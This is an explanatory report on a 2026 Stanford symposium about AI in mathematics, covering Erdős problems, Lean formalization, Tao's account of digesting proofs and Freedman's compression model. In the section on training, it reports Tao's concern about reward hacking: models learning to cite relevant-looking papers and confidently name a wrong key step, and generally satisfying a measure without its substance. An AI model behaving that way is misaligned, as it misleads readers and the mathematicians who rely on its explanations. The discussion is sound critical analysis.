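# The Stanford Future of Mathematics Symposium of May 2026: what AI does in mathematics and what stays with people

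## The meeting, its speakers and the state of AI mathematics in May 2026

The Future of Mathematics Symposium, a conference on artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematics, took place at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research on 1 and 2 May 2026. Its speakers were mathematicians, computer scientists and researchers from the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three of them, Terence Tao, Michael Freedman and Maryna Viazovska, hold the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. By then, AI systems had begun to prove statements that no person had proved, and several speakers discussed what this leaves for mathematicians to do. The student newspaper reported a rough consensus that AI is already changing how mathematicians work, but that the hardest parts of the work remain human.

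### Conjectures, proofs and proof assistants

A conjecture is a statement that has been proposed as true but not yet proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted facts to the statement, and it settles the matter for good if every step holds. For example, the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov devised a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, in which the size of each downhill step depends on the steps before it. A step that is too long overshoots the lowest point, so the method might swing back and forth forever, even though it seems obvious that it must settle there. Nesterov raised the problem in 1983, and for 42 years nobody could rule this out.

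A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text and that answers prompts in words, code or formulas. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are right, which matters a good deal in a subject where one false step ruins the whole argument. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put Nesterov's problem to ChatGPT in October 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the model kept returning wrong proofs, but the steps before the error included correct partial results that looked useful to Ryu. He checked each answer, kept the sound parts and fed them back with a new prompt. After about twelve hours of this, spread over three days, he had a proof for a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result.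 (He has since taken leave from UCLA to work at OpenAI.)

Ryu did the checking himself. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, one whose rules are exact enough for a computer. The most important one here is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. A Lean user sees a goal on the screen and applies moves, called tactics, until nothing is left to prove. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks the finished proof.

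In his symposium talk, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) used the schoolbook example that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Squaring gives n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so 2k² + 2k is the whole number that the definition requires. The user supplies that number and Lean does the algebra. On another slide, de Moura gave k = 2 as the reason why 3 is odd. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, rejects this because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. So a reader who trusts the kernel does not need to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

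Mathematicians call the rewriting of ordinary mathematics in such a language formalization. They collect the results in mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. By de Moura's count, it held more than 270,000 theorems in May 2026, in over 2.2 million lines of code from more than 750 contributors. Much of this work is slow and done by hand. In June 2025, 57 early-career researchers met in New York for a two-week workshop on Lean. Some of them worked eight hours a day for five days in the second week on the missing pieces of one result, the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The slowness of this work explains the interest in autoformalization, in which an AI system does the rewriting.

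Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, one of the leaders of that workshop, describes a limit of Lean in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Mathematical journals assess whether each paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and Lean can check only whether it is correct. For example, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but it can't determine whether anyone should care about that result.

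### The Erdős problems

Much of the evidence about AI in mathematics comes from one collection, the Erdős problems. Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician, posed them throughout his papers and letters, often offering cash prizes from ten dollars to several thousand. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began to gather them on a website for his own use, and by February 2026 the list had grown to 1,179 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the list suits AI companies because it is public and in one place, it lies mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well, and its problems range from minor to deep.

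The same features make it an unreliable measure. Most Erdős problems lead to little further mathematics once solved, and sometimes a problem is labelled "open" only because nobody has noticed an existing solution. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about a problem that looked too easy to be open, and it found a published answer. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found nine more in the same way. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column by February 2026. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had built an original proof with little human input.

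The first such claim failed within hours. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained a solution to problem 333 from a language model without human help. Another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 the pair had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Barreto had the proof checked by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. That same month a team led by Google DeepMind reported that a sweep through 700 problems marked open had yielded only four new solutions, along with nine forgotten ones.

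Problem 1196, a more serious problem, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) over all its members a. He guessed that if a set contains only very large numbers, its score can exceed one by only a tiny amount. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related Erdős conjecture in his doctoral work, tried to prove this one too but got stuck. In April 2026 Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, got a proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt.

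Earlier attempts at the problem had all begun in much the same way. The model's proof started from a formula that was familiar in neighboring fields but that nobody had thought to use here. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes Lichtman, who called the raw text "quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to find out what it meant. Lichtman had tried and failed to solve the problem himself. A few weeks before his own conference, he and Tao produced a shorter version of the proof that brings out the idea.

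### What AI could do when the meeting opened

The change had come quickly. In 2024 a Google system fell one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school students, and in July 2025 several AI models solved five of its six problems, enough for gold. Olympiad problems have known answers, so that result did not show whether AI could do research mathematics. Tao and three colleagues had meanwhile tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by a kind of artificial selection, on 67 research problems. It slightly beat the best known result on 23, equaled it on 36 and fell short on eight. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave AI systems one week to answer ten questions that mathematicians had answered in their own unpublished work. The systems solved more than half, with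 varying amounts of human help, although Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who looked over the attempts in circulation that week, judged most of them bogus. A complete Lean proof of Viazovska's prize-winning theorems, most of it the work of an AI system, also appeared that month. Tao cautioned in Quanta Magazine in April that the successes were scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures". Nobody could therefore say how often the models succeeded. Tao compared them to small jumping robots that can clear a six-foot wall but are nowhere near the summit of Everest, and none of them had yet settled a famous open problem.

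### Organizers, sponsors and speakers

Lichtman organized the symposium with the Futures of Mathematics Institute, a nonprofit. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) and its Intelligent Systems Laboratory co-sponsored it. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) lists Renaissance Philanthropy, BroadRiver Asset Management, OpenAI and KeyBank as further supporters, while Stanford University's event page, *Future of Mathematics Symposium* (2026), lists OpenAI as a co-sponsor. OpenAI also employed one of the speakers, Sébastien Bubeck.

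The three Fields Medalists gave the keynotes:

- Terence Tao of UCLA won the medal in 2006 for work across number theory, combinatorics and analysis. He argued that proofs now arrive faster than people can take them in.
- Michael Freedman won it in 1986, after he had proved the four-dimensional case of the Poincaré conjecture, a central problem about the shapes of spaces. He presented a mathematical model of which mathematics is worth finding.
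- Maryna Viazovska of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) won it in 2022. In 2016 EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) has her proving how to pack equal spheres most densely in eight dimensions; she and several collaborators then did the same for 24. She spoke about the Lean version of those proofs.

The other main speakers came from universities, institutes and companies.

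| Speaker | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardo de Moura | Amazon; chief architect at the nonprofit that develops Lean | Machine-checked mathematics |
| Kevin Buzzard | Imperial College London | Autoformalization |
| Clark Barrett | Stanford | A Lean platform for verification with AI help |
| Sébastien Bubeck | OpenAI | Results from OpenAI's GPT models |
| Thang Luong | Google DeepMind | Aletheia, an AI research agent |
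| Adam Brown | Google DeepMind | Benchmarks and the future of machine reasoning |
| Sanjeev Arora | Princeton | Self-reflection in AI systems |
| Sergei Gukov | Caltech | AI for long tasks with rare signs of success |
| Andrea Bertozzi | UCLA | AI in applied mathematics and teaching |
| Deirdre Haskell | Fields Institute, Toronto | The institute's work on AI |
| Ravi Vakil | Stanford; president of the American Mathematical Society | Remarks to the meeting |

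The affiliations on the conference program leave out some speakers' ties to AI companies. Stanford's page lists Freedman under Harvard, where he has a half-time research post, but he is also Chief of Mathematics at the AI company Logical Intelligence. Lichtman first wrote to the team formalizing Viazovska's proof in the autumn of 2025 on behalf of Math, Inc., whose system later finished the formalization, according to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*. The reported consensus is somewhat more credible because it leaned away from the inflated claims for AI that such ties might encourage. Still, the idea that mathematicians will keep the best part of their work is comforting to mathematicians and convenient for companies that want their help.

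### The rough consensus and its three claims

The Stanford Daily wrote that "AI tools are already reshaping how mathematics is done", but that the field's hardest problems "remain human", such as "defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding what questions ...". This is a reporter's summary of a theme the newspaper found in several of the leading talks. The symposium's participants did not draft or vote on a statement. The events of the preceding year strongly support the claim that AI tools are changing mathematics. The claim about what remains human covers three kinds of problem, and it could be true of some and false of others.

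People choose the questions. The Erdős problems fit this claim well enough. Erdős posed them, Bloom decided what the vaguer ones ought to mean, and Price picked one from the list on an idle Monday. The claim would be harder to defend if AI systems began to pose questions that mathematicians took up for their own sake.

It was already less clear in May 2026 that people also form the concepts. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations (ways of shuffling a deck of cards) for which a certain measure of complexity is as large as possible. It returned about 50 lines of code. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. Closer study showed that the permutations lying between such a pair form an enormous higher-dimensional cube, which nobody had asked the program to find.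 The program's output contained the structure, but people recognized it and saw that it mattered. Vakil had a similar experience in algebraic geometry, where a Google model's proof of a simple case suggested to him and his colleagues how the general argument should go. He wondered afterwards whether the idea was theirs or the model's.

The remaining claim, that people must understand the proofs, differs in kind because "remain human" can express a forecast or a value. The forecast is that AI systems will not manage the work, and a sufficiently good system would refute it. Litt expects that within 20 years AI tools will produce mathematics that is in many measurable ways better than any person's. Read as a value, the claim means that mathematics fails in its purpose if no person understands the result, however good the machines become. Bubeck seems to have had this second sense in mind when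 he told the symposium that people might soon outsource thinking but could never outsource understanding. An AI system cannot refute that view by proving theorems. Observers can still check whether mathematicians act on it by seeing whether they work to understand a correct machine-generated proof or simply use the result.

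## Terence Tao: proofs arrive faster than people can understand them

On the symposium's second day, Tao argued that a proof nobody understands is unfinished work, even if it is correct. He expects AI to prove a great many theorems, and he sees that abundance as the problem. Mathematics has been short of proofs for most of its history, and its journals, prizes and careers took shape around the shortage. Proofs are now becoming plentiful, but about as few people as before can absorb them. An unsigned transcript of his talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, went online two days later. He took the argument further in July in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, and published the lecture as an essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026).

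### Explicit and implicit goals

Mathematicians who try to prove a conjecture have one explicit goal, the proof. While working on it, they usually also learn how the argument connects to earlier results, which obstacles are serious, which technique gets past each one, and what might be worth asking next. By the end they can tell a colleague the story of the proof. They have also become better at solving problems, and people who read the paper pick up some of that skill. Tao calls these the implicit goals of a project. Nobody needed to write them down, because a person could hardly find a difficult proof without meeting most of them.

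An AI system can return a correct proof, verified in Lean, that takes an idea from a published paper without citing it, spends pages on routine steps and puts its one new idea in a subsection. No person becomes a better mathematician in the process. Tao compared the models to genies that grant a wish exactly as worded, so the wisher learns only afterwards what else he wanted.

In the July essay Tao connected this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The number of solved problems used to be a fair measure of the health of mathematics, because solving a hard problem tended to produce a new technique, students who knew it and eventually a textbook. Tao gives two reasons why AI is likely to break this link. Generative AI is designed to produce output that appears satisfactory, which makes it good at meeting a measure without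 achieving what the measure is meant to track. AI companies also have a financial interest in achievements that they can quote and compare. The first reason hardly applies to the correctness of a proof that Lean has checked, but Lean doesn't check any of Tao's implicit goals.

The Stanford Daily attributed to Tao a line from his keynote saying that mathematicians succeed if their work enables people to think and understand more clearly. Tao was quoting William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. He named Thurston in the talk, and his essay traces the remark to Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* of 1994. There Thurston denied that mathematicians are trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". According to Collas (2026), Thurston opened by setting aside the question of how mathematicians prove theorems and asked how they advance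 human understanding of mathematics. He was writing three decades before machines began to rival mathematicians at proofs, so the concern with understanding did not begin as a response to AI.

### Generation, verification and digestion

Tao divides solving a problem into three stages. Generation means finding a complete proof, and verification means checking that it has no errors. Digestion, his own term, means simplifying the proof, picking out its main ideas, connecting it to earlier work and new questions, and seeing how somebody might have thought of it. Until about 2025, people did most of the work at every stage. The stages took comparable effort, so mathematicians could focus mainly on generation. Anyone who had spent months finding a proof already understood it fairly well. AI has since made generation and verification much faster, while digestion, Tao said, "has not budged". He described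 a proof that has been verified but not digested as two-thirds of a proof.

His test for the missing third is whether someone can give a talk on the proof and take questions. A speaker who didn't understand a proof could still read it out line by line, but couldn't answer a listener who asked why the argument needs a certain assumption. By July Tao had turned the test into a rule for publication. He wrote that nobody should publish a result if its authors cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a proof assistant has verified the proof.

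Tao's example at Stanford was the proof of Erdős problem 1196, on primitive sets, which Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.4 Pro. The model took just over 80 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026), and produced about ten pages. One of the lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about the primes that number theorists know well. A human author would have cited it by name, but the model proved it from scratch without naming it. This makes the lemma look like a core part of the argument when it is only a small ingredient. A proof assistant would not flag this, because it is not a mathematical mistake.

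The digested version, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), came from a group of eight that included Price, Lichtman and Tao. It explains the idea through divisibility chains, sequences of numbers where each divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain, because no member of the set divides another. Suppose a rule generates chains at random. Each number a then has a certain probability of appearing in the chain, and these probabilities, added up over a primitive set, cannot exceed one. Erdős's score for the set adds up 1/(a log a) instead. So if some rule makes every large number a appear with a probability of roughly 1/(a log a) or more, the score of a set of large numbers can exceed one only slightly, if at all, as the conjecture states.

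The hard part is finding the rule for choosing the next number in a chain. Earlier mathematicians had in effect built their chains by repeatedly dividing a number by its largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. That rule favors some numbers over others, and the best previous bound was Lichtman's, at about 1.399. The model's proof in effect uses a random divisor, with probabilities given by the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool of number theory, and this removes the excess. From 12, for example, the chain goes to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, about 44 percent, and to 6 or 3 with probability log 2/log 12, about 28 percent each.

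Once the group had put the argument in this form, they could use it to settle another conjecture, made by Erdős and two colleagues in 1966, and a corrected version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long regarded as a master theorem for the area. It also gave a shorter proof of the conjecture that had made Lichtman well known. Price's prompt had concerned only problem 1196, so these further results are a fair measure of what digesting a correct proof can add.

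In his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026), Tao wrote that AI had made finding and checking a proof extremely rapid, whereas a coherent exposition took longer and needed expert attention. But the same post weakens his claim that digestion has not sped up, because AI evidently made the digestion of problem 1196 faster, although people steered it. Some of the paper's new results came from AI working alone, some from pen and paper, and some from people and AI working together, as when a person suggested an inequality and an AI tool tested or proved it. The group had a first version of the paper ready within weeks of the model's proof.

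### The incentive gap

Better AI could also make digestion less likely. Tao's example was the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, whose proof fills thousands of pages in hundreds of papers. If an AI system read all of them and produced a million lines of Lean code that proved the theorem, without structure or explanation, mathematicians would gain certainty that the theorem is true. But they would still want a well-organized version that people could study and reuse, and the volunteers who might have written one would have lost their main reward, because mathematicians honor whoever does something first. Tao calls this loss the incentive gap. Anyone who wrote one anyway would be tempted to copy pieces of the tangled code instead of writing better ones.

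Something close to this happened within two months, though with a different theorem. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered the company's model Sol to a Lean proof of a counterexample to one of Erdős's conjectures. The model wrote the proof's 1.2 million lines in three weeks. In a first-person account excerpted on skybrian's links page, the writer describes the code as sometimes horrible and sometimes decent. The writer also looked through it for something useful and found proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory, a deep part of number theory whose formalization had seemed a fantasy a month before.

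Tao accepts tangled code when people only want to know that a statement is true. For this "merely true" formalization, he would let AI work freely. When people also want code that others can read and build on, he said in May, they have to direct the work and give AI only small, well-defined tasks. AI soon became very good at such tasks. In June he reported that it was finishing almost every task in his own number theory formalization project within hours, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026). Weeks earlier, the same tasks had kept volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean busy for weeks at a time.

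Someone in the Stanford audience raised a counterexample to the incentive gap. Szemerédi's theorem states that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. The first proof was complicated and opaque. Later proofs established nothing new, but mathematicians celebrated them because they made the theorem clearer. Tao agreed that digesting a proof can earn credit and that the first person to prove a theorem is often not the best one to explain it. But he worried that if AI produces ten or a hundred results on the level of Szemerédi's and there is only one Timothy Gowers to digest them, most will wait. This seems right, but the gap is narrower than the example of the million lines suggests. Mathematicians will probably still get credit for clarifying a famous theorem, and middling results are the most likely to go unexplained.

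Tao wants mathematicians to shift some of the prestige from whoever first proves a result to the people who verify and digest the proof. Weinreich, who calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), doubts that this can work. Checking a flood of machine-written papers, Weinreich writes, "doesn't sound prestigious. It sounds boring." Good papers already struggle to find a single referee. The objection is strongest against verification, which proof assistants can take over. Rewriting an argument so that it opens up new problems, as the group did with 1196, is more like ordinary research, and mathematicians have rewarded that before.

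### The backlog on the Erdős problems website

Tao took his figures for the problem of volume from Bloom's website. In September 2025, about 380 of the roughly one thousand problems counted as solved. During a chaotic period early in 2026, people and AI systems together solved about 50 more. Progress stopped for a while once everyone had tried the easy ones, then picked up again in the weeks before the symposium, partly because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Between 600 and 700 problems remained open.

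A wiki attached to the site tracks AI contributions and has a "pending assessment" section for claims that nobody has examined yet. The section used to hold one or two entries at a time, but in a post on the social network Mastodon, Tao counted nearly twenty, which he called unprecedented. He showed the Stanford audience a typical one. The contributor had used GPT-5 many times to obtain a bound, and the draft had passed several AI checks, but the contributor wrote, "I do not have time to verify every detail of the proof carefully". The contributor had laid claim to the problem and left the tedious checking to somebody else. When such posts were rare, volunteers would spend an hour looking at one.

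The backlog has only twenty entries, and the site attracts them because its rules welcome certain kinds of AI contribution. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, is much stricter and has neither the AI results nor the queue. More importantly, the entries are waiting for someone to check them, so the backlog is mainly a shortage of verification. If the site accepted only proofs with a Lean certificate, much of the queue might disappear without anyone understanding the proofs. Tao thought this filter would help, but he predicted that a flood of formally correct, undigested proofs would follow. The backlog in May could not confirm that prediction. His example of the unnamed Mertens's theorem is better evidence about digestion, because that proof was known to be correct.

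Tao compared AI to the automobile. Faster cars did not solve the transport problems of cities laid out for pedestrians, and past a certain point more cars made the traffic worse. He would like mathematics to have some areas with unrestricted AI, like freeways, and some with none, like streets closed to cars.

### Whether AI can write the explanations

The clumsiness of the 1196 proof may be temporary, since a model that can find a proof can presumably learn to explain it. Tao concedes much of this. At Stanford he said that asking another AI to improve the exposition "helps a little". In Philadelphia he assumed for the sake of argument that AI would soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and he expected its writing to improve considerably too. His essay also includes supporting evidence from the second round of First Proof, a contest built on unpublished research questions. Experts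 graded the answers of four AI systems on exposition as well as correctness. For seven of the ten problems, they judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision.

Tao argued in Philadelphia that prose can also be too smooth. When a person writes a paper, the hard places tend to show. Readers may see where to slow down from an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that the author has plainly rewritten several times. An AI system that polishes every step equally removes these signals along with the typos. As an example, Tao showed a page from a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, covered in notes that Tao had made when he was younger and very frustrated. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose own open problem was solved by an AI system reports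 something similar. The proof was well written on the surface but gave little intuition, and it continued through complications where most people would have stopped to look for a simpler way.

This is a good argument against a certain style, but better instructions might fix that style. A model could mark the steps that readers are likely to find hard. An honest history of the false starts would be harder to produce, since companies keep the workings of their models secret and, in Tao's view, it is hard to see how the models reach their results.

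In July Tao published an example of what he means by digestion, in which AI helped both to find the result and to digest it. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a map given by polynomials can be undone in a small neighborhood of every point, then it can be undone everywhere. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three-dimensional space. Anyone can check by hand that the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so no inverse can exist. But the formula looks miraculous, because as many as 1,329 coefficients have to cancel for the map to be locally invertible, and they do.

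In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao draws on explanations others had already found to rebuild the map from school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The multiplication therefore can't be undone globally, but it can be undone locally if the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic. A small change to the polynomials then moves the roots only slightly, and one can still tell which root belonged to which factor. The remaining step is to cut the construction down to three dimensions while keeping both properties. Tao does this with a calculation, and he admits that he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why it works.

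Weinreich takes this post as proof that AI will do the digesting too, and describes it as a report of AI-generated thoughts. People would then be like a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of one win or two draws but contributes nothing. Weinreich's description does not match Tao's disclosure, in which Tao wrote that he had used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and to confirm several calculations. The novice would also fail Tao's test, because he could not explain the moves.

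Weinreich also argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, and that reading someone else's account, however clear, does not have the same effect. This is harder to answer than Weinreich's first point. If so, even excellent AI explanations would leave people with a weaker grasp of mathematics than they had when they wrote their own. Tao's practice somewhat supports this, since he describes the Jacobian post as an exercise for himself. AI explanations can make proofs easier to understand, but people still have to work through them, and they have limited time to do so.

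### Whether training can teach digestion

Another questioner at Stanford asked whether developers could train models to digest proofs through human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they rate highly. "My short answer is no," Tao said. His main reason was reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. If graders give points for citing earlier work and pointing out the key step, a model might learn to cite papers that look relevant and to announce a key step confidently, whether or not it is the right one. The resulting papers could do more harm than papers with no explanation, because they would mislead readers about what matters.

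His other reason is that mathematicians sometimes recognize a paper's importance only years later, when it turns out to connect with another field. No score available on the day of publication could have reflected this. Tao made the same point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, when he said that the worth of an idea depends partly on what other people later do with it. Base ten, for example, is so useful largely because everyone else uses it.

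At the July congress he expanded this into a longer account of what solving a problem involves. He started with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, then added conditions. The solutions must be correct, or the stream of false proofs of famous conjectures would count as progress. People must also be able to understand them. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, he mentioned the prospect of 100,000-line proofs that even the people who typed the prompts can't understand. Other mathematicians must then accept the result and use it in their own work. Finally, it should enter the textbooks, with the right proof in place of the first one. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable, since engineers and physicists rely on textbooks rather than the latest journals. AI depends on it too,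 because models learn from the theories that people have spent centuries organizing.

His reply about reward hacking holds best for these late stages, because a grader today can't observe whether a community will find a result fruitful in ten years. It holds less well for much of what went wrong with problem 1196. A human or machine reviewer can notice that a lemma is Mertens's theorem, and Tao would allow AI filters to catch missing attributions and incoherent writing as long as people make the final judgment. Some measures are also harder to cheat than a rubric. One could test whether students who are given an explanation can then solve a related problem, though this would be slow and expensive. Reward hacking is a reason to distrust a model's score, but models might still learn to explain things well if their general abilities keep improving. Tao seems to allow for that, since he assumed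 in July that AI writing will get much better.

### Mathematics that can absorb AI

If people can take in only so many proofs, one option is to look for mathematics where nobody needs to read most of them. Tao's model was the Polymath projects, earlier collaborations in which dozens of mathematicians worked on a problem together through blogs and wikis. The best known began after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 70 million apart. Zhang had not tried to minimize the number, and within about a year the project had reduced it to 246. The problem suited collaboration because it could be divided into parts, progress was easy to measure, and partial progress was useful. Polymath projects petered out because somebody had to read every comment and check every contribution by hand.

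Lean removes much of that burden. In 2024 Tao started the Equational Theories Project, an algebra project about operations that combine two things into a third, as addition and multiplication do with numbers. The participants listed 4,694 possible laws for such an operation, including the commutative law, a∘b = b∘a, and the associative law, (a∘b)∘c = a∘(b∘c). For each law they asked which of the other 4,693 follow from it, making 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions in all.

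The commutative law does not imply the associative law. Averaging is commutative, because the average of a and b is the same as that of b and a, but it is not associative. Averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. Most of the questions about whether one law implies another would take a graduate student about an hour each, but Tao said he did not have 22 million graduate students.

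The participants started with the tools that took the least effort. Automated theorem provers, a kind of program that existed in the 1990s, settled about 95 percent of the questions, and a mix of other methods brought the figure past 99 percent. About a hundred very hard questions were left for people. Anyone could claim a cluster of questions, a dashboard showed how many were still open, and contributors translated each other's arguments into Lean. They settled every question within three months.

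Tao said that by 2026 a leading language model could answer 99.9 percent of such questions and supply Lean proofs, but it took about 30 minutes on each. At that rate, a single model would need 11 million hours, or more than 1,200 years, to work through the whole list. If the success rate is exact, about 22,000 questions would still be open at the end. Tao advises saving expensive models and human experts for the questions that cheap programs can't answer.

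The finished table had a second use. A small open-source model, asked only whether one law implies another, was right 55 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Tao helped set up a contest to write a one-page cheat sheet for such models, and the best entries raised the figure to between 80 and 90 percent. Contestants could use as much AI as they liked, because the cheat sheets could be judged by their scores alone, without referees.

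The project avoids indigestion because hardly anyone cares about any single one of its 22 million answers. People are interested in the whole table, and it is enough for each entry to be correct. Tao sees similar room for AI in explicit number theory, where specialists work out the exact constants in known estimates. When one paper improves a constant, all the results that depend on it should update, as in a spreadsheet, but few people enjoy doing this by hand.

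Famous conjectures are different, because mathematicians value them partly for what they learn in trying to prove them. On 3 September Tao applied this to the problem of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, always stay smooth. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reproduces part of his warning that an AI solution could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". He imagined a company running the whole search in private, which would technically settle the question but add almost nothing to mathematics. Five days later OpenAI announced that it had resolved the problem.

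## Michael Freedman: measuring which mathematics is worth finding

Tao's talk was about what should happen to a proof after AI has found it. Michael Freedman's keynote was about what an AI system should try to prove when nobody has given it a problem. There are infinitely many provable statements, and almost all of them are worthless. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give what they call the silliest example. Joining every pair of ten proven statements with the word "and" produces about 100 new statements, all of them true. Joining those in pairs produces about 10,000, and after five rounds there are about 10³², none of which contains any new information. The number of zeros doubles with every round, which is why they call the growth doubly exponential.

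A program that deduces whatever it can will get lost in this material. The Stanford Daily reported that Freedman described the goal as guiding AI agents to stay on a reasonable track. He proposes to steer them by compression, which means shortening mathematics by naming a pattern once and reusing the name. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the keynote, argues that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of all valid deductions, and that it differs from the rest in how well it compresses under layers of definitions, lemmas and theorems. Freedman and his three co-authors all have posts at Logical Intelligence, whose theorem-proving system Aleph checked the paper's theorems in Lean.

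### Place notation and two models

Their oldest example is place notation. Someone whose only numeral is a stroke for one needs 999 strokes to write 999. With added symbols for ten and a hundred, 999 takes nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones, or 27 symbols.

Aksenov and colleagues study this in two simple models, called here the number model and the string model. In the number model, an expression is a collection of basic pieces, and all that matters is how many there are of each kind. (Mathematicians call this a free abelian monoid. With one kind of piece, it is the whole numbers under addition.) In the string model, or free monoid, an expression is a row of letters whose order matters, so "abba" differs from "baba". The researchers argue that the number model fits mathematics better, even though a formal proof is a string of symbols in a definite order.

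Both models allow names for longer expressions, as "100" names a hundred ones. The expansion function f measures how much the names help. For a given set of names, f(s) is the largest length r such that every expression of length up to r can be written with at most s pieces, where a name counts as one piece. Suppose every power of ten has a name. Then f(27) is 1,998, because 1,999 is the first number that needs 28 pieces. With nine more pieces, f(36) is 19,998. Every further nine pieces multiply f by about ten, so it grows exponentially. The general theorem is that with base b and n kinds of basic piece, f(s) grows in proportion to b^(s/(n(b − 1))).

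Other sets of names strike a different balance between reach and memory.

| Named numbers | Names up to 10¹⁰⁰ | Reach with s pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the last | 9 | between s² and s³, up to constant factors |
| Powers of ten | 100 | grows like 10^(s/9) |
| All square numbers | 10⁵⁰ | every number, once s is 4 |

The last row follows from Lagrange's theorem that every whole number is a sum of at most four squares. For example, 999 is 31² + 6² + 1² + 1². Four pieces are always enough, but nobody could remember the 10⁵⁰ names this requires. Aksenov and colleagues think that human mathematics works near the middle row, where a modest number of names can express a great deal.

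In the string model, a modest stock of names hardly helps because there are so many strings. Two letters form 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, or about 10³⁰. The two letters and 100 names can make at most 102^s different rows of s pieces, which exceeds 2¹⁰⁰ only when s reaches 15, so some strings need at least 15 pieces. At length 200, some strings need at least 27 pieces even with 200 names, nearly twice as many. In the number model, going from 100 to 200 raises the maximum by only one piece, because 99 takes 18 pieces and 199 takes 19. That model has only about 200 numbers to cover, compared with about 10⁶⁰ strings of length 200.

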